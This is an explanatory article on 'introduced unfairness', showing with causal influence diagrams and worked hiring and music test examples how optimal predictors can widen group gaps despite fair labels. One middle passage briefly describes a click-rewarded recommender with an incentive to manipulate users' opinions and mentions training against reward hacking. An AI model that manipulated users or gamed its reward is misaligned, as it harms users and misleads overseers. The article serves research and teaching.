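# Introduced unfairness: why optimal predictors can be unfair despite fair training labels

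## Background: group gaps, causal diagrams and incentives

Introduced unfairness is inequality between groups that a machine-learning model adds to whatever inequality its training labels already contain. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*. They contrasted it with the familiar problem of unfair data leading to unfair models, as when a model that learns from prejudiced hiring decisions tends to repeat the prejudice. Introduced unfairness can arise even when the labels are fair. For example, a model can learn from labels that show no difference between men and women and still give women lower scores on average.

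A perfectly accurate model outputs each person's label, so its predictions have the same gap between groups as the labels. Any extra gap has to come from errors. Most models receive only part of the information that decides the outcome, so even the best possible rule makes some errors, and these can affect the two groups unequally.

### Measuring what the model adds

The setting is supervised learning. A developer has records of past individuals, and each record includes a label (Y), the outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether an applicant passed a test. Each record also includes features, the variables the model receives as input. The model uses a new person's features to make a prediction (Ŷ). The sensitive attribute (A) is the group membership at issue, such as gender or race, and it may or may not be one of the features. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from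 the label.

The optimal predictor is the rule with the lowest expected loss among all rules that use only the given features. It is an idealisation, since real training uses finite data and a limited class of models. It is used to separate unfairness caused by how the developer set up the task from unfairness caused by doing the task badly.

To describe inequality, Ashurst and colleagues compare averages. For any numerical variable V, the average total variation (ATV) is

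ATV(V) = E(V | A = a1) − E(V | A = a0),

where E is the expected value, a0 is a baseline group and a1 a marginalised group. In plain words, it is the group gap in V. Introduced total variation (ITV) is then the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the labels:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|.

Suppose that 60% of men and 50% of women pass a test, and that a model predicts a pass for 65% of men and 40% of women. With men as the baseline, the ATV is −0.10 for the labels and −0.25 for the predictions, so the ITV is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. ITV is positive if the model introduces variation, zero if it reproduces the amount in the labels, and negative if it reduces it. ITV compares the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so a model that turned a ten-point gap in favour of men into a ten-point gap in favour of women would have an ITV of zero.

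A model that faithfully copied prejudiced labels would have an ITV of zero, so someone has to judge whether the labels are fair before ITV is useful. In the strict sense, labels are fair if they have no group gap, so that ATV(Y) = 0. In a looser sense, they are fair if people accept them as the benchmark even though some gap remains, perhaps because the test is sound and one group did slightly worse on it.

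Almost any careless rule can introduce a gap, for example by rejecting every woman, so we learn little about training from finding one that does. Ashurst and colleagues therefore asked when *every* optimal predictor has a positive ITV, and they call introduced variation "incentivised" in that case. Requiring this of every optimal predictor matters in practice because if even one lacks the extra gap, a developer could in principle switch to it without losing accuracy. Otherwise, removing the gap means accepting a higher loss or changing the set-up, and better training on the same task will only bring the model closer to an unequal rule.

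### How to read a causal influence diagram

An optimal predictor's behaviour depends on how its inputs relate to the label and to the sensitive attribute. Ashurst and colleagues represent these relationships with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that also shows a decision and what it is optimised for. Influence diagrams go back to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in the 1980s, and were traditionally used to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once training has optimised it.

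Their fairness example is a hypothetical university that predicts the grades of applicants in order to decide whom to admit. Its diagram has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade
- high school → predicted grade ← gender
- grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

A student's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and the education affects their university grade. The predictor receives high school and gender as inputs, but not race. By assumption, gender has no effect on grades in this cohort. The graph represents a model in which each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it, and of chance. The predicted grade is the exception, because its function is not fixed until training selects one for accuracy.

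Two variables in a causal graph can be associated even when neither causes the other. The theorems rely mostly on rules known as d-separation, which determine when information about one variable can be informative about another. In the *chain* race → high school → education, a student's race helps predict their education, but adds nothing once the school is known. In the *fork* predicted grade ← high school → education, the predicted grade and education are associated because the school influences both, and the association disappears among students of the same school.

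The *collider* behaves the opposite way. Knowing a common effect can create a link between its causes, and so can knowing a later consequence of that effect. In gender → predicted grade ← high school, two arrows meet at the predicted grade. Gender and school are unrelated in the cohort as a whole. But if the predictor marks women down, then among students with the same middling prediction, the women will tend to come from better schools, since something must have made up for the deduction.

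A path is open when the middle variable of every chain and fork on it is unknown and every collider on it is known, either directly or through one of its effects. Given what is known, two variables are d-connected if at least one open path joins them and d-separated if none does. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1988 that d-separated variables are statistically independent whatever probabilities one assigns to the graph. D-connected variables are guaranteed to be dependent only for some choice of those probabilities.

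This gives a test of which inputs matter. A feature is *requisite* if it is d-connected to the accuracy node given the prediction and all the other features. High school is requisite because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy is open. Gender is not, because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first is the chain gender → predicted grade → accuracy, whose middle node is known. The second goes through the collider at the predicted grade to high school, where it is blocked because the school is also known. There is always an optimal predictor that uses only requisite features, so the university can ignore gender without losing accuracy.

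### Value of information and response incentives

The same test works for variables that the predictor does not receive. A variable has *value of information* if receiving it would let the predictor achieve lower loss. To check whether this is possible, we add an arrow from the variable to the prediction and check whether the new input is requisite. Race fails this test in the university's diagram because the known high school already blocks the chain from race to the grade. Earlier researchers had proved that a variable that fails the test never has value of information. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the converse, that a variable that passes has value of information in at least one model with that graph. This means no better test is possible from the graph alone.

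The university's optimal predictor has no use for race as an input, but its output still depends on race because it uses high school, which race influences. The concept of a *response incentive* describes this kind of dependence. A variable has a response incentive when every optimal decision rule changes its output in some case if that variable is changed. This is possible only if the variable influences a requisite feature, which can be checked by deleting the arrows from all non-requisite features into the prediction and then looking for a path along the remaining arrows from the variable to the prediction. In the university example, the deletion removes gender's only arrow but leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade.

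Everitt and colleagues tied this to counterfactual fairness, a definition by Kusner and colleagues from 2017. It requires that a person's prediction would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different. In symbols, for a person with attribute a and given features, and for any alternative attribute a′,

Pr(Ŷ under a′ = ŷ | features, a) = Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | features, a).

The 2021 theorem states that all optimal predictors are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. This sharpens an earlier result by Kusner and colleagues, that a prediction can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is upstream of the prediction. Gender and race are both upstream of the predicted grade, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. However, all optimal predictors are unfair only with respect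 to race, because gender has no response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed removing high school as an input. This eliminates the path from race to the prediction, and no response incentive remains on either attribute. In this small example, the only input left is gender, which carries no information about grades, so the university can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. The change also gives race a value of information that it lacked before, because no known school now blocks the chain from race to grades. If some other input, such as a postcode, turned out to correlate with race, using it would improve the predictions and the unfairness would return.

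A model can also have zero ITV and still be counterfactually unfair. Suppose the university keeps high school as an input and trains the model to predict the average grade at each school. The average prediction for each racial group then equals that group's average grade, so ITV is zero. But if schools differ in quality, the predictor is counterfactually unfair with respect to race, because counterfactual fairness rules out any influence of race on the prediction, including influence through real differences in schooling. ITV only measures whether the model widens the gap already present in the grades.

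Both kinds of analysis require someone to know the causal structure, though qualitative knowledge is enough. An auditor may know that ability affects both a test score and later job performance without being able to measure ability. The auditor can therefore examine a system before it is built, or a proprietary one whose outputs are secret. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the graph can rule out an incentive, but confirming one takes data. Even ruling one out guarantees only that some optimal predictors, not all of them, are free of the problem. If two grades are equally likely for a student and the loss counts only exact matches, a predictor could break the tie by gender and still be optimal. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for steering personal AI assistants, classes the 2021 analysis as descriptive because it starts from a given graph and identifies the incentives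 in it. That description is reasonable, although the redesign of the grade predictor shows that identifying an incentive can lead quickly to a fix.

### From observation incentives to introduced unfairness

The fairness work grew out of research at DeepMind on what optimisation leads AI systems to do. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) defined an "observation incentive", which later papers call value of information, and applied it to a famous dispute over admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had admitted men at a higher rate than women, and the difference arose because women applied to more competitive departments. Pearl had argued that this was not discrimination, since gender affected admission only through the choice of department.

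The 2019 paper describes two hypothetical universities that both use applicants' department choice but no other information about gender. The first uses it to fit the right number of students into each department. The second uses it as a proxy for gender, to covertly skew the student body. The causal path from gender through department to admission is the same in both, so they differ in their objectives rather than in that path. The first university gains nothing from learning an applicant's gender, while the second may gain a good deal.

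Everitt and colleagues conceded that an outsider may be unable to discover a real university's objective. This is mostly not a problem for a machine-learning system, because the developer chose the loss function and the inputs. The 2022 paper builds on the idea that judging a prediction requires examining both what training optimised and the path that led to the prediction.

A flaw of observation incentives is that they cover anything that would be useful to know, even if it cannot affect the actual decision. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) noted that a pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. They introduced response incentives to cover what does affect the decision, and the 2021 paper combined the two lines of work.

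Everitt and colleagues noted in that paper that their approach was not restricted to counterfactual fairness, because one could ask whether all optimal decision rules violate any given definition of fairness. They left for later work a criterion for path-specific effects, which measure an attribute's influence along some causal paths and not others. Everitt, Carey and colleagues listed fairness among their next directions in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a progress report from the same year.

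The 2022 paper applied the "all optimal predictors" test first to the group gap, using a hiring test and a music test as examples, and then to path-specific effects, using the scoring of degrees. Two of its four authors, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, came from the incentive research. Carolyn Ashurst was at the Alan Turing Institute, and Silvia Chiappa, at DeepMind, had already published on path-specific fairness. The paper draws on the concepts of the earlier work, and the proof of its main criterion for ITV adapts the 2021 proof for response incentives. The practical advice can be the opposite, however, because the 2021 paper removed an input, while the 2022 paper describes cases in which adding the sensitive attribute as a feature removes the incentive for a wider gap.

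Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. According to FHI, the group's purpose was to study incentive concepts with causal models and apply them to AI safety. Safety researchers have their own reasons to ask what an optimal system responds to. They want a system to respond when someone presses its shutdown button, so a response incentive is desirable in that case, though it is usually undesirable when the system would respond to an applicant's gender.

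Everitt and colleagues also ask what a system has reason to influence. Their 2021 paper gives the example of a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows can change a user's opinions, and changed opinions can produce more clicks, so the diagram has a path from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward. They call this an instrumental control incentive, and it is a sign that the system may manipulate users. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method against reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring), uses the same criterion. It proves that an agent trained with its method has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards when it chooses an action, while an agent trained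 with ordinary reinforcement learning does.

Fairness has become a small part of this programme. The Causal Incentives Working Group still gives "safe and fair" AI as its aim, but the 2022 paper is the only one on its 2019 to 2024 list of papers whose title or summary is about fairness. The others cover topics such as deception, human control, harm and how to recognise an agent. A 2023 tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), did include a part on fairness, which used the 2021 and 2022 papers to distinguish auditing a finished model from auditing a training procedure. In a series of introductory posts, Everitt, Fox and colleagues returned to the hiring example and named a formal understanding of proxies as an open question. More recent work by members is on other topics. *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns what capable agents must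 have learned about their surroundings. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study honesty, and proves that training by feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI system, even if the feedback is perfect.

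## A hiring test: how the loss function can widen a small gap

Ashurst and colleagues begin with a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is the applicant's degree, which is either maths or statistics. Among men, 80% have a maths degree and 20% a statistics degree, and these proportions are reversed among women. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Gender affects the result only through degree, so the diagram is gender → degree → result, with another arrow from degree to the prediction.

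Men therefore pass at a rate of 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506, and women at a rate of 0.494. The gap between the groups in the labels is 1.2 percentage points.

The optimal predictor depends on the loss function. Under mean squared error, the best output for people who pass with probability p is p. Mathematicians get 0.51 and statisticians 0.49, so the average predictions for men and women equal their pass rates. Under zero-one loss, the output must be 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), and the loss counts only errors. Predicting a pass for a mathematician is wrong 49% of the time and predicting a fail is wrong 51% of the time, so the optimal predictor passes every mathematician. By the same reasoning, it fails every statistician.

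| | Men | Women | Gap | ITV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | |
| Predictions under mean squared error | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Predictions under zero-one loss | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.588 |

The gap grows fifty-fold for a tiny gain in accuracy. The zero-one predictor is right 51% of the time. If there are as many women as men, a rule that passed everybody would be right 50% of the time and have no gap. But that rule would not be optimal, so training for accuracy moves the predictor away from it.

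The label gap is the 0.6 difference in the share of mathematicians multiplied by the 0.02 difference in the pass rates of the two degrees. Zero-one loss in effect replaces the 0.02 with 1. If the pass rates were 50.1% and 49.9%, the label gap would shrink to 0.0012, but the prediction gap would still be 0.6. The gap widens only because the two pass rates are on opposite sides of 50%. With pass rates of 71% and 69%, the optimal predictor would pass everyone, and ITV would be −0.012.

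### Which graphs allow an incentive

Theorem 11 of the 2022 paper shows that, in general, a graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has a positive ITV exactly when some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. A requisite feature is one that may still help to predict the label once the other features are known. Degree meets both conditions, since it helps to predict the test result and is associated with gender.

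The soundness half of the proof shows that there is no incentive without a requisite feature that is d-connected to the attribute. Suppose that no such feature exists.

1. Some optimal predictor uses only requisite features.
2. A group's average prediction under this predictor depends only on how those features are distributed in the group.
3. D-separated variables are independent, so the features have the same distribution in both groups.
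4. Both groups therefore have the same average prediction, and ITV = 0 − |ATV(Y)|, which cannot be positive.

This holds for any loss function and any size of gap in the labels. The argument relies only on independence, so someone who knows the joint distribution of the variables but not the graph can use it too.

Proving the other half, completeness, requires constructing, for each graph that meets the condition, a model that has an incentive. The standard completeness proof for d-separation does not carry over, because it relies on setting the behaviour of every variable freely, and here the prediction has to be optimal. Ashurst and colleagues instead construct the models case by case in an appendix.

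One construction applies to graphs with a directed path from the feature to the label. The feature is an exact copy of the attribute, as in the hiring test if every man were in maths and every woman in statistics. The chance of passing is 51% for one value of the attribute and 49% for the other. Under zero-one loss, the optimal prediction copies the feature. The prediction gap is then 1 and the label gap is 0.02, so ITV is 0.98.

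Another construction covers graphs in which the feature and the label share a hidden cause. In its simplest form, the label is 1 for 60% of each group and −1 for the other 40%, so the labels have no gap. The feature equals the label for everyone in the first group and is always 0 in the second. The predictor gets everyone in the first group right, so their average prediction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The best guess for everyone in the second group is 1, so their average is 1. The prediction gap and ITV are both 0.8. The second group gets higher predictions only because most labels are 1, and if most were −1, everyone in that group would get −1.

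Mean squared error would remove this gap. Predictions for the informative group would not change and would still average 0.2. The best prediction for the other group would be its expected label, which is also 0.2. In both constructions, the gap comes from forcing an uncertain prediction to one extreme. Changing the loss function is not always enough, however. In the music test in the next section, a gap remains under mean squared error.

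The hiring test shows why a graph can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one. The same graph describes a test with pass rates of 51% and 49% and one with pass rates of 71% and 69%, but under zero-one loss there is an incentive only in the first case.

### Separation and sufficiency

ITV is related to two established fairness criteria. *Separation* requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute given the label. For yes/no outcomes this is equalised odds, which means that among people who pass, the model predicts a pass equally often for men and women, and the same holds among people who fail. *Sufficiency* requires the label to be independent of the attribute given the prediction. For yes/no outcomes this is predictive parity, which means that a predicted pass is equally likely to be correct for men and women.

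If the label is 0 or 1 and predictions lie between 0 and 1, separation implies ITV ≤ 0. To see why, let r₁ be the average prediction among people who pass and r₀ the average among people who fail. Under separation these averages are the same in both groups, so a group with pass rate p has an average prediction of r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

ATV(Ŷ) = (r₁ − r₀) × ATV(Y).

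The factor r₁ − r₀ lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in the predictions cannot be larger than the gap in the labels. Swapping the roles of label and prediction shows that if predictions are 0 or 1, sufficiency implies ITV ≥ 0.

The zero-one predictor in the hiring test violates separation. Among applicants who go on to pass, it predicts a pass for 81% of the men and 21% of the women. Yet it satisfies sufficiency, because everyone it marks as a pass is a mathematician, and mathematicians pass 51% of the time regardless of gender. An audit that checked only predictive parity would find nothing wrong. The method in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) turns scores into yes/no decisions that satisfy sufficiency, and keeps violations of predictive parity to at most twice the largest calibration error. But sufficiency does not prevent a widened gap, so methods like this may still produce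 one.

Separation is stricter than ITV ≤ 0. The squared-error predictor has an ITV of zero but violates separation. Men who pass are more often mathematicians than women who pass, so they get slightly higher scores on average. For outcomes with more than two values, Ashurst and colleagues replace the group gap with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The information a model introduces about the attribute then equals the violation of separation minus the violation of sufficiency.

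### Disparity amplification

Part of this was already known. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2021), which the 2022 paper does not cite, compares the gap in a model's predictions with the gap in the construct, the quality that the decision is really about. In a bail decision, the construct might be whether a defendant commits another crime, while the label records only whether the police rearrest them. A model has disparity amplification if the gap in its predictions is larger than the gap in the construct.

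When outcomes are yes/no and the labels record the construct accurately, this is the same as a positive ITV. Yeom and Tschantz had shown that, in this case, a model that satisfies equalised odds cannot amplify the gap, and one that satisfies predictive parity cannot reduce it. They also showed that a model can satisfy predictive parity with a gap arbitrarily close to 1.

The two measures give different results when the labels are biased. Suppose that men and women are equally able and that the 0.012 gap comes from a flaw in the hiring test. The squared-error predictor reproduces that gap, so its ITV is zero, but it has disparity amplification because the true gap is zero. Yeom and Tschantz also allow for intermediate cases, in which a fraction α of the label gap is real and the prediction gap may be at most α times the label gap. With α = 0.5, the limit in the hiring test would be 0.006.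 The construct is usually unobservable, so α has to be an assumption, much as ITV depends on a prior judgement that the labels are fair.

Yeom and Tschantz also showed that applying a threshold to a calibrated score can create a large gap between groups. A score is calibrated here if, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 succeed. In their example, half of each group succeeds. Everyone in group 0 gets a score of 0.5. In group 1, a few of those who will fail get a score of 0, and everyone else gets a score slightly above 0.5, say 0.51. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, so the scores have no gap. But a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.51 would accept nobody from group 0 and 98% of group 1. As the higher score gets closer to 0.5, with the cut-off still between the two scores, the gap in acceptance rates approaches 1.

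In the hiring test, accuracy requires a huge gap. This example is weaker in that respect, because the cut-off only permits one. A score of exactly 0.5 is a tie under zero-one loss, so a rule that accepted all of group 0 would be just as accurate and would have a gap of only 0.02.

### How much of the gap comes from rounding

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate what a yes/no predictor inherits from its labels from what rounding adds. They define the *margin complement* as the rounded prediction minus the score. For a mathematician in the hiring test it is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and for a statistician it is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. The average is 0.294 for men and −0.294 for women, a gap of 0.588. Adding the gap in the scores gives the whole gap in the predictions:

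0.012 (inherited) + 0.588 (rounding) = 0.6.

The rounding part equals ITV here because the scores have the same gap as the labels and rounding widens it. With pass rates of 71% and 69%, rounding would contribute −0.012 and cancel the inherited gap.

In their own, more extreme example, a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and its model has gender as its only input. Rounding the scores at one half rejects every woman and accepts every man, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

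Plecko and Bareinboim also divide both parts by causal path: the direct effect of the attribute, its indirect effect through variables it influences, and "spurious" association through background factors such as age. They prove that the difference in the optimal score along each path exactly equals the difference in the outcome. The proof assumes that the predictor receives the attribute and that there is no hidden confounding. The result still holds in the hiring test when gender is left out, because gender adds no predictive information once the degree is known.

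They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether offenders in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending, but it had a significant direct effect on the score. Rounding at 50% contributed to the racial difference along all three paths. They also studied intensive-care records from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-IV dataset), using a rule that keeps the half of patients at highest risk in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to be in that half. Rounding increased this effect, and the increase was concentrated in a small minority of patients.

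The split matters for law as well as for diagnosis. US discrimination law can permit a difference between groups if it comes from a factor that the business needs to consider. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that this leaves open whether rounding may enlarge the difference. If an employer may consider degrees, what they call weak business necessity would permit the original difference of 0.012 but not the 0.588 that rounding adds, and strong business necessity would permit both.

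Recent studies show that amplified gaps can have other causes, and that a threshold does not always amplify a gap. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines automated scoring of students who are learning English. It measures amplification as the model's gap in high scores minus the labels' gap, which is ITV without the absolute values, and traces it to the small number of English learners in the training data. More data on these students could help, but no amount of data would change the optimal rule in the hiring test. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), language models decided whether complaints deserved money, and group gaps stayed within half a percentage point under every decision rule, including thresholds. The study set no margin of equivalence in advance, so this does not establish that the rules are equally fair. But the result fits the arithmetic above, since a threshold widens a gap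 only when enough members of the two groups fall on different sides of it.

### Accepting applicants at random

Many decisions have to be yes or no, so a developer cannot always switch to mean squared error and use the score. For these cases, Ashurst and colleagues suggest accepting each person with a probability equal to their score. The company would then accept 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians by lottery, and the gap would return to 0.012. The lottery's decisions would match the test result 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% for the threshold.

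The loss of accuracy is small only because the scores are so close to one half. For applicants with a score of 0.9, a threshold is right 90% of the time and a lottery 82%. In a related result, *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that when the number of places is fixed, adding more noise to the assessment can only worsen the quality of those selected.

A more direct challenge comes from Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*. They studied a commercial file that assigns a race to each American voter by picking the most likely category. In North Carolina, the file undercounted Black voters by 28.2% relative to their own reports. Picking the most likely category accounted for 11.9 points of this, and miscalibrated scores accounted for the rest. Drawing each label at random according to the scores removed the first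 source of bias but lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 77.6%. A rule that assigned all the labels jointly matched the same totals with 84.1% accuracy. It can give different labels to two people with the same 50% score, and it mostly leaves confident predictions unchanged. Dong and colleagues also proved that, with optimal scores, if the totals matter at all, some joint rule does better on accuracy and totals combined than any rule that decides each case independently.

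This is a good argument against lotteries when the aim is to get the totals right, but getting the totals right can leave the gap between groups unchanged. With equal numbers of men and women, half of all applicants pass the hiring test, and the threshold already accepts exactly that share. A joint rule that matched the overall pass rate would therefore accept every mathematician and leave the gap at 0.6.

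A joint rule that sees only degrees cannot beat the lottery on the group gap either. If a rule accepts a share x of mathematicians and a share y of statisticians, its gap is 0.6(x − y) and its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.01(x − y). Any such rule with a gap of 0.012 in the same direction therefore has an accuracy of 50.02%.

A rule that also uses gender can be slightly more accurate, at 50.4%. To accept 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women, it would select 63% of the male mathematicians, no male statisticians, all the female mathematicians and 37% of the female statisticians. This follows the pattern in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), where the most accurate randomised fair classifier needs to randomise for at most one type of person in each group. But a man with a maths degree can be rejected where a woman with the same degree is certain to be accepted,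 which may be unlawful and which many people would consider unfair. The lottery treats them alike, but it leaves nearly everything to chance.

Some decisions avoid the problem because they do not have to be yes or no. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of an insurance payout, which can vary continuously with the prediction and so needs neither a threshold nor a lottery. Dong and colleagues also recommend using continuous scores wherever the task allows.

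## A music test: how a hidden attribute turns fair labels into unequal scores

In the hiring test, switching from zero-one loss to mean squared error removed the extra gap. Ashurst and colleagues show that the switch does not always work, using an example adapted from a paper by Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac. In their example, a model predicts whether students will pass the final test of a music course. Its only input is the result of an initial test, which is biased against talented women.

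Half of the students are men and half are women, and half of each group have high musical aptitude. On the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass, regardless of gender. The initial test passes every high-aptitude man but only 90% of high-aptitude women. It also passes 5% of the low-aptitude students of either gender. The diagram has these arrows:

- gender → initial test ← aptitude → final test
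- initial test → prediction
- final test → loss ← prediction

Half of the men and half of the women pass the final test, so the labels have no gender gap. On the initial test, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass.

The model cannot see gender, so its best scores depend on what the initial result means for students in general. Averaged over men and women, 95% of high-aptitude students pass the initial test. By Bayes' rule,

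P(high aptitude | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Similarly, a student who fails has a 5% chance of high aptitude. A student whose chance of high aptitude is q will pass the final test with probability 0.05 + 0.9q, so the score is 0.905 after a pass and 0.095 after a fail, regardless of gender.

Under mean squared error, the model outputs these scores. Men pass the initial test 5 percentage points more often, so their average score is higher by 0.05 × (0.905 − 0.095) = 0.0405. Under zero-one loss, the model predicts that students will repeat their initial result, and the gap is 0.05. ITV is therefore about 0.04 under mean squared error and 0.05 under zero-one loss, even though the labels are fair in the strict sense.

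Every high-aptitude man passes, so a man who fails must have low aptitude, but a woman who fails has a 9.5% chance of high aptitude. A model that cannot tell them apart gives both the same score, which is too high for the man and too low for the woman.

### When a better loss function is not enough

For P-admissible losses, such as mean squared error and cross-entropy, outputting the expected label given the features is optimal. Theorem 13 of the 2022 paper gives the conditions under which an incentive for positive ITV is still possible with such a loss. The graph must meet the conditions of Theorem 11, so some requisite feature must be d-connected to the sensitive attribute. The attribute must also not be a feature itself, and it must be d-connected to the loss given the features.

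The added requirement is Everitt and colleagues' graphical test for value of information, which checks whether the attribute is something the model lacks and might be able to use. The music test meets this requirement because the initial result is a collider between gender and aptitude. Giving the model that result as an input opens the path gender → initial test ← aptitude → final test → loss. The hiring test doesn't meet the requirement, because the degree is an input to the model and blocks the only path from gender to the test result.

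The proof shows that if the added requirement fails, some optimal predictor has an ITV of zero. X denotes the features and a denotes a person's group.

1. Under a P-admissible loss, some optimal predictor outputs E(Y | X). The average prediction for group a is then E(E(Y | X) | a).
2. If the attribute is one of the features, or is d-separated from the label given the features, then learning a person's group adds nothing. So E(Y | X) = E(Y | X, a).
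3. Averaging E(Y | X, a) over everyone in the group gives E(Y | a), the group's average label.

Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average label, so the two gaps are the same. Step 2 does not hold in the music test. For people who fail the test, E(Y | X) is 0.095, but E(Y | X, a) is 0.05 for men and 0.136 for women.

Theorem 11 has a converse, but Theorem 13 gives only a necessary condition. A graph can meet that condition and still not allow positive ITV. Suppose there are two racial groups, and the university from the grades example replaces high school with postcode, which depends on race but has no other connection to grades. The condition holds because race is hidden and would be useful. But the best score for each postcode is a weighted average of the two groups' mean grades, so it lies between those means. The gap in the predictions therefore cannot be wider than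 the gap in the grades.

### Adding gender as a feature

If the sensitive attribute is a feature, the added requirement of Theorem 13 fails, so no P-admissible loss can create an incentive for positive ITV (Corollary 14). This holds for any graph and any relationship between the variables.

With gender as a feature, the model applies Bayes' rule to men and women separately. A man who passes the initial test has high aptitude with probability 0.5/0.525 = 0.952, and a woman who passes with probability 0.45/0.475 = 0.947. The optimal scores under mean squared error become:

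| Student | Share of own group | Score without gender | Score with gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man, passed initial test | 52.5% | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Man, failed | 47.5% | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman, passed | 47.5% | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Woman, failed | 52.5% | 0.095 | 0.136 |

Both groups now average 0.5, and ITV is zero. (The table in the 2022 paper prints 0.01 for men who failed, but the paper's assumptions give 0.05. With 0.01, the averages would not match.) Expected squared error falls slightly, from 0.0860 to 0.0851.

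Chiappa and Isaac had already observed something similar for linear models fitted by least squares, which remove the bias in a feature if they also receive the sensitive attribute. In the music test, such a model would score women about 0.04 higher than men with the same initial result. This equalises the two groups' averages, but it overrates women who passed, whose true chance is slightly lower than men's. The optimal predictor makes nearly all its correction among those who failed, where the initial result is misleading.

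This result counts against "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it never sees the sensitive attribute. Here the labels are fair, and hiding the attribute from the model causes the gap in scores.

### What the remedy leaves unfair

Adding gender doesn't change the model's predictions under zero-one loss. All four scores stay on the same side of one half, so the model still predicts that students will repeat their initial result, and ITV is still 0.05. A developer who needs yes/no decisions would have to combine the new scores with a lottery or something similar.

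Ashurst and colleagues point out that the remedy also lowers the scores of women who passed the initial test, and that talented women among them may reasonably object. The loss is only 0.002, but these women did well on a test that was biased against them, and the model now gives them lower scores because they are women.

A larger problem is that adding gender as a feature doesn't close the gap between high-aptitude men and women. Without it, the men average 0.905 and the women 0.824. With it, they average 0.907 and 0.826, so the gap is 0.081 in both cases. The group averages match only because low-aptitude women now score 0.081 more than low-aptitude men, when previously the two scored the same. The model cannot identify the talented women who failed, so it raises the score of every woman who failed, and most of them have low aptitude. The ITV is zero because the group averages match, even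 though talented women still score less than equally talented men.

The predictions are also counterfactually unfair before and after the change. Some talented women fail the initial test but would have passed it as men, and a model that uses the test carries this unfairness into its predictions. The 2021 paper's fix would be to drop the initial test. Everyone would then score 0.5, which would make ITV zero but the model useless.

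ITV and counterfactual fairness also lead to different conclusions in the university grades example, where mean squared error creates an incentive for counterfactual unfairness but not for positive ITV. An auditor who wants counterfactual fairness would object to the use of high school, while one who accepts the grades as a benchmark and checks ITV would find nothing to fix. They disagree about whether differences in schooling should count, and neither criterion alone can settle that.

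The law may also rule out the remedy. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of job-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An orchestra that used the music model to select applicants would probably break that rule, because the model gives a failed initial test a score of 0.136 for a woman and 0.05 for a man. A model that uses only the initial test result also has a gap, equal to 0.05 times the difference between its scores for a pass and a fail, so the gap disappears only if both get the same score. The orchestra's best option would be a better initial test.

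### How often it happens in random models

Both examples use numbers chosen to make a point. To see how often positive ITV arises without such choices, Ashurst and colleagues used PyCID, an open-source library for causal influence diagrams, to generate random six-variable models. They sampled 1,000 models whose graphs met the conditions of Theorem 11 and 1,000 whose graphs met those of Theorem 13. ITV was above 0.01 in 20% of the Theorem 11 sample under zero-one loss, and in 16% of the Theorem 13 sample under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference.

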